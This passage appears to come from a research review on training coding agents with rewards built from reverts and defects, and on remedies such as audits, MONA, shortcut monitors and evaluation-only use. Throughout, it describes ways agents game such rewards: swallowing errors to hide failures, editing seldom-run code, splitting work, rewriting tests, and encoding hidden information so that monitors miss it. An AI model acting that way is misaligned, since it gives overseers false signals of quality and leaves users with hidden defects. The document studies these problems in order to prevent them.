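The evidence suggests that agent code needs moderately more fixes. Xia and Miller, and *Who Finishes the Job?*, both found increases of roughly half when comparing code within repositories, using different datasets and different ways of identifying fixes. Both intervals extend almost to no difference, so the increase could be small.

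Fixes can also increase without an increase in bugs if a team looks harder for faults in an agent's code, or if asking the agent takes so little effort that the team repairs small faults it would otherwise leave alone. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, agents wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to their own changes, whereas Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) tracked 508 agent-made files and found that people made about 83% of the later commits.

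These figures mostly count different work. People do most of the general maintenance, while agents often repair their own recent mistakes.

Some early follow-up work continues the original task rather than repairing it. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 such commits, 14 either finished the same feature or fix or moved on to the next in a series. A trainer who suspects an agent of splitting its work would need to allow for this existing habit.

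### Survival depends on where the code is

A file's size and recent history are better predictors of whether developers will change it than the code inside. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues trained models to predict which files with agent code would change later. They scored each model by how often it ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't, where guessing scores 0.5. A model based on the words in the code scored 0.70, while a simpler one based only on the file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months scored 0.78.

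An agent rewarded for code that survives could therefore gain by adding it to small, rarely changed files. The choice of files already explains part of agent code's apparent survival advantage. When the researchers adjusted for each file's history, the hazard ratio for agent code rose from 0.83 to 0.88.

Xia and Miller found that agent code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share merged without review came with about 6% more maintenance. An agent could therefore improve its record by working in projects with careful reviewers. If those reviewers prevented bugs, the improvement would be real, but the agent would get credit for their work.

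*Will It Survive?* also tested whether agent code lasts only because its defects surface late. If so, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to agent code than of the changes to human code. The shares were 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code, and the researchers saw no sign of late-surfacing defects. That is mildly reassuring, but the study used keyword rules and followed some code for only five months, shorter than the typical lifetime of a Linux kernel bug.

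### Telling quality from evasion

Codex's revert rate of 6.1% could reflect good code, easy tasks, code that ran too rarely to fail, or changes that teams found hard to undo. In Kraishan's data, Codex's code contained fewer suspicious security patterns than human code, which is some evidence of quality. Its median pull request changed 63 lines, compared with 52 for people, so the size of its changes alone probably didn't keep them from being reverted. But users chose which agent got which task, and nobody measured how often the edited code ran.

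None of these studies compared the same model on the same tasks before and after training with a penalty for reverts. A trainer would need that comparison to find out what the penalty teaches an agent. The trainer would also need a control, which would be a third version of the model trained for equally long with shuffled penalties.

Each version would work in an identical copy of each project. The tasks should include risky work that is worth doing, and the agent should be free to decline it, since a high penalty can make declining the best choice. Reviewers would then spend the same amount of time auditing each change for defects, without knowing which version wrote it. They would need to test error handlers and rare conditions as thoroughly as the main path, or the audit would have the same exposure bias as the reward.

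If reverts fell after training, the other measurements would help to explain why:

| What the agent learned | Defects found by the audit | Other signs on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| To write better code | Fewer | Follow-up fixes fall along with reverts |
| To do less of the work | Fewer | It declines more tasks or leaves more requirements unmet |
| To edit quiet code | About the same | The functions it edits run less often |
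| To hide failures | About the same | Faults that testers cause on purpose produce fewer visible errors |
| To make changes hard to undo | About the same | Fixes replace reverts, and fewer changes revert cleanly |
| To split its work | About the same | It opens more pull requests per task, and each one is smaller |

The audit should count unmet requirements separately from defects, because half a feature will usually have fewer defects than a whole one. The number of runs should come from production records made before the edit. To test how hard a change is to undo, the trainer could add the commits that other developers made over the next month and then try to revert the change. Some of those commits won't apply to the agent's version of the code, so this would work only for part of the sample.

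A real agent might improve its code and learn some evasion at the same time. The audit would allow a rough estimate of each. Suppose the revert rate falls from 11.5% to 6%, which is 0.52 times its old level, while the share of changes with a defect falls from 20% to 16%, or 0.8 times. If defects cause all the reverts, the chance that a defect leads to a revert has fallen to

$$\frac{0.52}{0.8} = 0.65$$

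times its old level. Better code explains the 20% drop in defects, and something else must explain the further 35% drop in reverts per defect. That could be evasion, but it could also happen if the remaining defects were milder, so reviewers should grade how much harm each one would do.

Audits take a lot of work but need fairly few tasks. Detecting a fall in defective changes from 20% to 15% takes about 900 tasks per version at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Reviewers would also start from the change itself, so SZZ's errors wouldn't affect the result.

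The trainer can't learn from the copies what real teams would revert, so the trainer would also have to give the versions live work. Detecting a fall in reverts from 11.5% to 6% takes about 400 merged changes per version if the changes are independent. It's best to assign tasks at random within each project, because giving each whole project to a single version would require more changes. With 100 changes per project and a correlation of 0.02 between changes in the same project, the number needed per version would roughly triple to 1,200.

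The timing of bug fixes can also be a sign of gaming, and *Will It Survive?* provides a baseline. The hazard ratio for changes to agent code, relative to human code, was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards, so developers changed agent code relatively less often as time passed. If an agent had learned to leave faults that stay hidden until a 90-day window closes, bug fixes to its code should instead become more common after day 90, relative to those for human code.

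## Which changes to the reward remove the incentive, and which only move it?

Audits remove the most incentive, because a trainer who inspects code changes whether or not anything went wrong can catch defects that nobody would otherwise find. Scoring by task also removes the gain from splitting work. Weighting defects by exposure and penalizing known tricks mostly move the gaming to places the trainer can't measure well. No published experiment has tried these remedies on a reward based on reverts and defects. The evidence below comes from tasks with immediate rewards, and the rest is reasoning from the incentives.

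### Weighting defects by exposure

The same fault costs the agent about 110 times less in the accountant's daily report than in the shop's checkout, because its chance of discovery within 90 days is 0.9% instead of 99.99%. A trainer could correct for this by dividing each penalty by the fault's chance of discovery, $\pi$:

$$E[\text{penalty}] = P(\text{defect}) \times \pi \times \frac{\lambda_D}{\pi} = \lambda_D\,P(\text{defect})$$

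*Inverse propensity weighting* divides the penalty for each discovered defect by the chance of discovering it, so on average the penalty depends only on the quality of the code. Recommender systems use it for a similar problem, because people can't click on items they never saw.

For the fault in the report, the weight is 1/0.009, or about 111, so the penalty for a fault that somebody finds rises from 2 to 222. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes to such code contain the fault, and the team traces every failure. On average, people find 1.8 of the 200. About one time in six they find none and the agent loses nothing, and otherwise it loses 222, 444 or more. What the agent learns from all 1,000 changes then depends on the one or two whose faults happen to be found. Measuring the average penalty as precisely as in the checkout would take about 140 times as many changes.

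Recommender and ranking systems have the same problem. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Raja and Vats, 2025) reports that the method often has high variance and is unstable. *Accelerated Convergence for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Jagerman, 2020) shows that large weights slow training down. Trainers can cap the weights, but a lower cap brings back more of the bias (*Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, 2015). With a cap of 10, the average penalty for the fault in the report would be 0.18, still 11 times less than in the checkout.

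The weights also have to be accurate, as *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) points out. A trainer can count how often code runs, but not how many failures go unnoticed. If the agent swallows errors so that people notice only one failure in 100, a trainer who looks only at run counts will keep the weight at 111, and the average penalty will fall from 2 to 0.02. The agent could also inflate the run count. A nightly job that calls the new function 1,000 times with the same input would bring the weight down to about 1 while testing only one case.

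Dividing by usage is simpler. Dey and Mockus propose crashes per user as a measure of a release's quality, which makes sense for comparing releases. But $R$ penalizes each faulty change once, however often it fails, so dividing by usage would overcorrect. The checkout fault draws one penalty in 90,000 runs, while the report fault draws an average of 0.009 penalties in 90 runs. The average penalty per run would therefore be nine times smaller in the checkout, which would give the agent a reason to take its risks there. Counting every failure would remove this difference, but the numbers for the report would be as noisy as before.

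Neither correction works for code that nobody uses. As Dey and Mockus observe, a release with no users has no crashes, whatever its quality.

### Audits and targeted tests

With an audit, the trainer decides how likely an inspection is. Let $a$ be the share of changes that reviewers audit and $s$ the chance that an audit finds a defect if there is one. Then

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - (1 - \pi)(1 - as)$$

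Suppose $s$ is 80% and reviewers audit half of the changes to seldom-run code. The chance of finding the fault in the report rises from 0.9% to 40.5%, and the agent's average penalty for it rises from 0.018 to 0.81. A weight of 2.5 would raise that penalty to the full 2.

Auditing only 10% of these changes would still help. Reviewers and users together would find about 18 of the 200 faults instead of 1.8, and the weight would be about 11. The trainer should pick the audited changes at random after the agent has finished, so the agent can't take extra care only with the ones reviewers will see.

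Some checks need no reviewer. The shop could restore its backup to a spare machine every month, which would expose a broken restore script on the first attempt. It could also deliberately make the tax service fail and see whether the checkout reports an error. Such tests exercise code that ordinary use rarely runs, but they find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a trainer needs some outside information of this kind. They consider an automatic check that accepts every correct answer but may also accept wrong ones. The check gives the same rewards whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same records. Any alarm computed from those records will therefore go off equally often in both cases, and no correction computed from them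 alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking some of the correct ones. $R$ likewise rewards merged changes with undiscovered defects as if they were correct, at least until the defects surface.

They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a check that covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a wrong answer with the right ending, which the model could copy. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model got 95.2% of answers right, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them. Every audit result was accurate, but reviewers of real code make mistakes.

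Random audits can fail if the penalty is too small. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where a submission could pass without solving the problem by defining its own test function. They audited a third of the passing attempts by running the problem's real tests. About a quarter of attempts were hacks at the start. When the researchers picked the audited attempts at random, hacks made up 46% to 56% of attempts by the end, compared with 53% with no audits.

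A passing attempt received a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a hack caught in an audit −2.5. With a one-in-three chance of an audit, a hack received about 1.5 on average, which was still more than an ordinary failure.

Li and colleagues had much more success when they audited the problems with the fewest passing attempts first. Their training method compares 16 attempts at the same problem, so a hack gains the most when few other attempts pass. It gets almost seven times as much reinforcement if it is the only pass as it does if 12 attempts pass. Auditing in this order cut hacking to nearly zero within about ten training steps, using about half as many audits. It worked in all three runs. Auditing 20% of passing attempts was enough, but auditing 10% left hacking at 40% to 45%.

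A project merges only one version of each change, so a trainer using $R$ has no such groups and would have to rely on a larger penalty. In a second environment, an arithmetic task called Countdown-Code, the researchers scaled the penalty up to match the audit rate. Hacking fell below 1%, but the models' solve rate on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than that of models trained with the targeted audits. Auditing every passing attempt did about as well as targeting, so the loss probably came from the noise that the scaling added. The weights in that experiment were about 3.6, so a weight of 111 could do far more harm.

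A trainer can also have a model inspect every change. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a grading agent reads all the attempts at a task, runs its own checks, and ranks the passing attempts by approach, precision, minimality, side effects and consistency with the codebase. Training then moves credit from worse solutions to better ones without changing the total. For example, two passing attempts that would each have received 0.5 might instead receive 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting model passed more tests in later training and used fewer steps.

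Grading took about ten minutes per group, which is slow for training but much faster than waiting 90 days for a defect. The grader could catch a swallowed error before the merge. But because it also rewards minimal changes, it might score a patch that skips a missing address higher than one that repairs the faulty import program.

The agent can still lower $s$ under all of these checks. Reviewers with an hour per change will miss more in code that scatters simple logic across many files, and Li and colleagues warn that training would push a model toward whatever the stronger check misses. Audits still help, because an agent can no longer escape scrutiny just by working where few people look.

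### Counting tasks, refusals and value

Giving one credit per task removes the gain from splitting only if someone other than the agent defines the task. An agent that writes its own tickets could split those instead. The trainer also needs a list of requirements written before the work starts, so that an agent that delivers half of the payment fix doesn't earn full credit.

Counting refusals is harder. Cursor had to start counting Composer's broken tool calls as failures, and an agent that declines a task can escape a penalty in much the same way. Suppose declining costs the agent $d$, while a surviving change still earns 1 and a reverted one loses $k$. The agent then gains by attempting any task with a revert risk of

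$$p < \frac{1 + d}{1 + k}$$

With $k = 9$ and $d = 1$, the limit rises from 10% to 20%, so the agent would attempt the fix for double charging, which has a 15% risk. But it would also attempt the cosmetic cleanup of the payment code, which has the same risk and is worth doing only if the risk is below 4%. A single penalty for refusals can't be right for both tasks.

Rewarding the value delivered would solve this. If a success earns its benefit $b$, a revert loses its cost $c$, and declining earns 0, the highest risk the agent will accept matches the shop's on every task. The agent would then attempt the double-charging fix and decline the cleanup.

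This is difficult because somebody has to estimate $b$ and $c$ for every task. A few very valuable tasks would also dominate training, much as large exposure weights do. An agent that could influence the estimates would gain by exaggerating them, so the people who want the work should make them before the agent begins.

Questions need separate treatment. The trainer could count a question as a deferred edit if the agent could have found the answer in the code, and treat other questions as neutral. Telling the two apart takes judgment, and an agent could learn to ask questions that only look necessary.

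### Making changes easy to undo

A trainer can also stop rewarding changes that are hard to undo. The easiest way is to penalize each fault once, whether the team reverts the change or repairs it with a new commit. This requires tracing each repair to the original change, which the newer attribution tools can do for most ordinary bugs.

Requiring a tested way to undo each change would also protect the shop. Before the merge, an automated job could install the change in a copy of the system, place some orders, restore the old version and check that the orders are still correct. This would catch a migration that deletes data the old code needs. It would also slow some work, because developers would have to keep old data and interfaces for a while. A few changes, such as sending an email to every customer, can't be undone at all.

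An undo test that passes on the day of the merge may fail three weeks later, once other code depends on the change, so the test should run again during the observation window. The agent shouldn't write the test, since it could write one that is too easy to pass.

### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) asked a Gemini model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. It earned one reward for valid tests and another for passing code. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, because these made the reward for passing code easier to get. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

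Ordinary training produced this trick because it gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes that connection. It trains the agent to choose whichever action $a$ in situation $s$ gives the highest value of

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code.

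In a second experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA made decent decisions without using nationality.

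For merged code, this approach would mean rewarding the agent for a reviewer's judgment at the time of the change and ignoring what happened afterwards. The reward would then not favor faults that appear after day 90. But the trainer couldn't use reverts as the approval signal. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model later made, the model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

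A predictor trained on past reverts would probably cause similar trouble, because it would give good scores to code with sparse logging. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same risk with prediction markets, where traders might spot a hidden trick and bet that it will succeed.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. If the agent submits a whole patch as one action, it can still include code that swallows an error, and the reviewer has to notice it. Shorter steps would make each review easier but require more reviews.

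MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts at first took for a mistake. They advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems, whose risks were still limited, and recommended better monitoring instead.

MONA may reduce performance on the intended task much more when approval is imperfect. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the third of the original environments, a small grid in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time after MONA training with perfect approval. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned model, the best agent never cheated but did the intended task only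 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to do either.

### Penalizing suspicious behavior

A trainer can also monitor how the agent reaches its result. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that records every command, network access, version-history operation and file edit in an attempt. It penalizes attempts that match a list of known shortcuts, such as searching for the original pull request or opening the page that contains its solution. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of attempts and adds any new shortcuts it finds to the list.

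The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Benchmark | Solved through shortcuts, without → with monitor | Solved cleanly, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% |

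The share of attempts that used a shortcut, successfully or not, fell from 37.76% to 1.31%. The total share of solved tasks fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a trainer who looked only at the pass rate would have thought the monitor made the model worse. The main weakness is that "cleanly" means only that the monitor detected no shortcut. A solution that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as a clean success, so the table can't show how much gaming shifted to shortcuts the monitor doesn't detect.

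A similar monitor for merged code could look for deleted log lines, swallowed errors and migrations that destroy old data. But good engineers sometimes do these things too, whereas an agent has no honest reason to look up the solution to its task. Suppose 5% of changes are evasive, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of evasive changes and 90% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it would flag 45 evasive ones and 95 honest ones, so about two thirds of the changes it penalized would be honest.

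Li and colleagues took their LeetCode environment from an earlier benchmark that measured how inaccurate monitors affect training. That benchmark compared penalizing flagged attempts with screening, which drops them from training. Without any intervention, the model hacked about 79% of test problems. With a perfect monitor, penalties cut this to about zero and screening cut it to 0.9%, and neither harmed the model's coding.

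With less accurate monitors, penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening but harmed the model's coding more. Across all levels of monitor accuracy, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At the same monitor accuracy, coding performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with penalties. Screening was less reliable partly because it kept correct answers that also attempted the hack, so the model kept attempting it. Cursor's trouble with discarded tool calls is another reason to be wary of screening.

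Even a monitor that catches 90% of hacks can fail to deter hacking if the penalty is small. In one run, a caught hack earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, while a missed hack earned 3.5. Hacking therefore earned 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure. Lowering the reward for a caught hack to −0.5 would bring the average down to −0.1, but it would also increase the penalty for honest solutions wrongly flagged as hacks.

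Monitors can also become less accurate during training. One language-model judge's accuracy on hacks fell from about 67% before training to about 50% during it. In runs where hacking became dominant, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, and some models wrote much longer answers, which the judge handled badly. There were too few of these runs to establish that the models had learned to evade the monitor.

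Penalties for gaming may also fail if honest work earns too little reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the tests that graded them. The models' early attempts at cheating failed, so they tried to solve the problems instead. Most problems were too hard, and the models soon returned to cheating with a method that worked. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them honestly. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. A coding agent may be easier to keep honest if its tasks are within its ability.

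### Using reverts only to evaluate

A trainer could also keep reverts and defects out of training and use them only to judge finished models. The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an argument for this about AI alignment in general. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce a good model, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer trains each model normally, discards those that fail and keeps one that passes, the chance that it is good is

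$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, and passing is easy to fake, the chance probably stays near 10%, because training turns bad models that fail into bad models that pass.

The same reasoning supports using revert rates for evaluation. A model's revert rate should be more informative if training never rewarded the model for hiding defects. Usage and team habits would still distort the rate, but in similar ways for two models working on similar tasks.

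The benefit depends on some of the models being good. The essay acknowledges that if only 1% of methods work and good models are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. A commenter adds that the methods may succeed or fail together. If they all fail, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of ten models passes. Repeatedly choosing the best of many versions would also start to select for evasion, though much more slowly than training on every change.

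A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to drawing a sharp line between training and evaluation, because most training objectives already overlap with the measures developers hold back for evaluation, and some measures are more useful for training. For a coding agent, tests and audits seem better suited to training because they are quick and the trainer can improve them. Reverts seem better kept for evaluation because they take a long time to appear and are easy to influence without improving the code.

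This option is slow, because each comparison needs hundreds of merged changes and a full observation window. The developer also has to avoid training the next model on code that survived its window, because that would bring the revert record back into training.

### Can real users keep the reward honest?

Cursor and the Qwen Team draw different lessons from their own training. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but they expect real users to notice, which effectively makes each attempt a bug report that Cursor can use to improve the reward. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

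The two positions overlap. The Qwen Team also calls users the most faithful judges of an agent's work, and Cursor has had to change its reward twice. They differ mainly on how likely developers are to discover the next way an agent games the reward. The Qwen Team's monitor needed a reviewer to keep searching for new shortcuts, while Cursor noticed Composer's falling edit rate through its own monitoring.

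Users are most helpful for catching gaming that gets in their way, such as refusing a task or asking pointless questions, and much less helpful when the agent hides a failure. If a checkout swallows an error and charges no tax, customers have little reason to complain, so nobody will report the bug unless someone at the shop looks for it.
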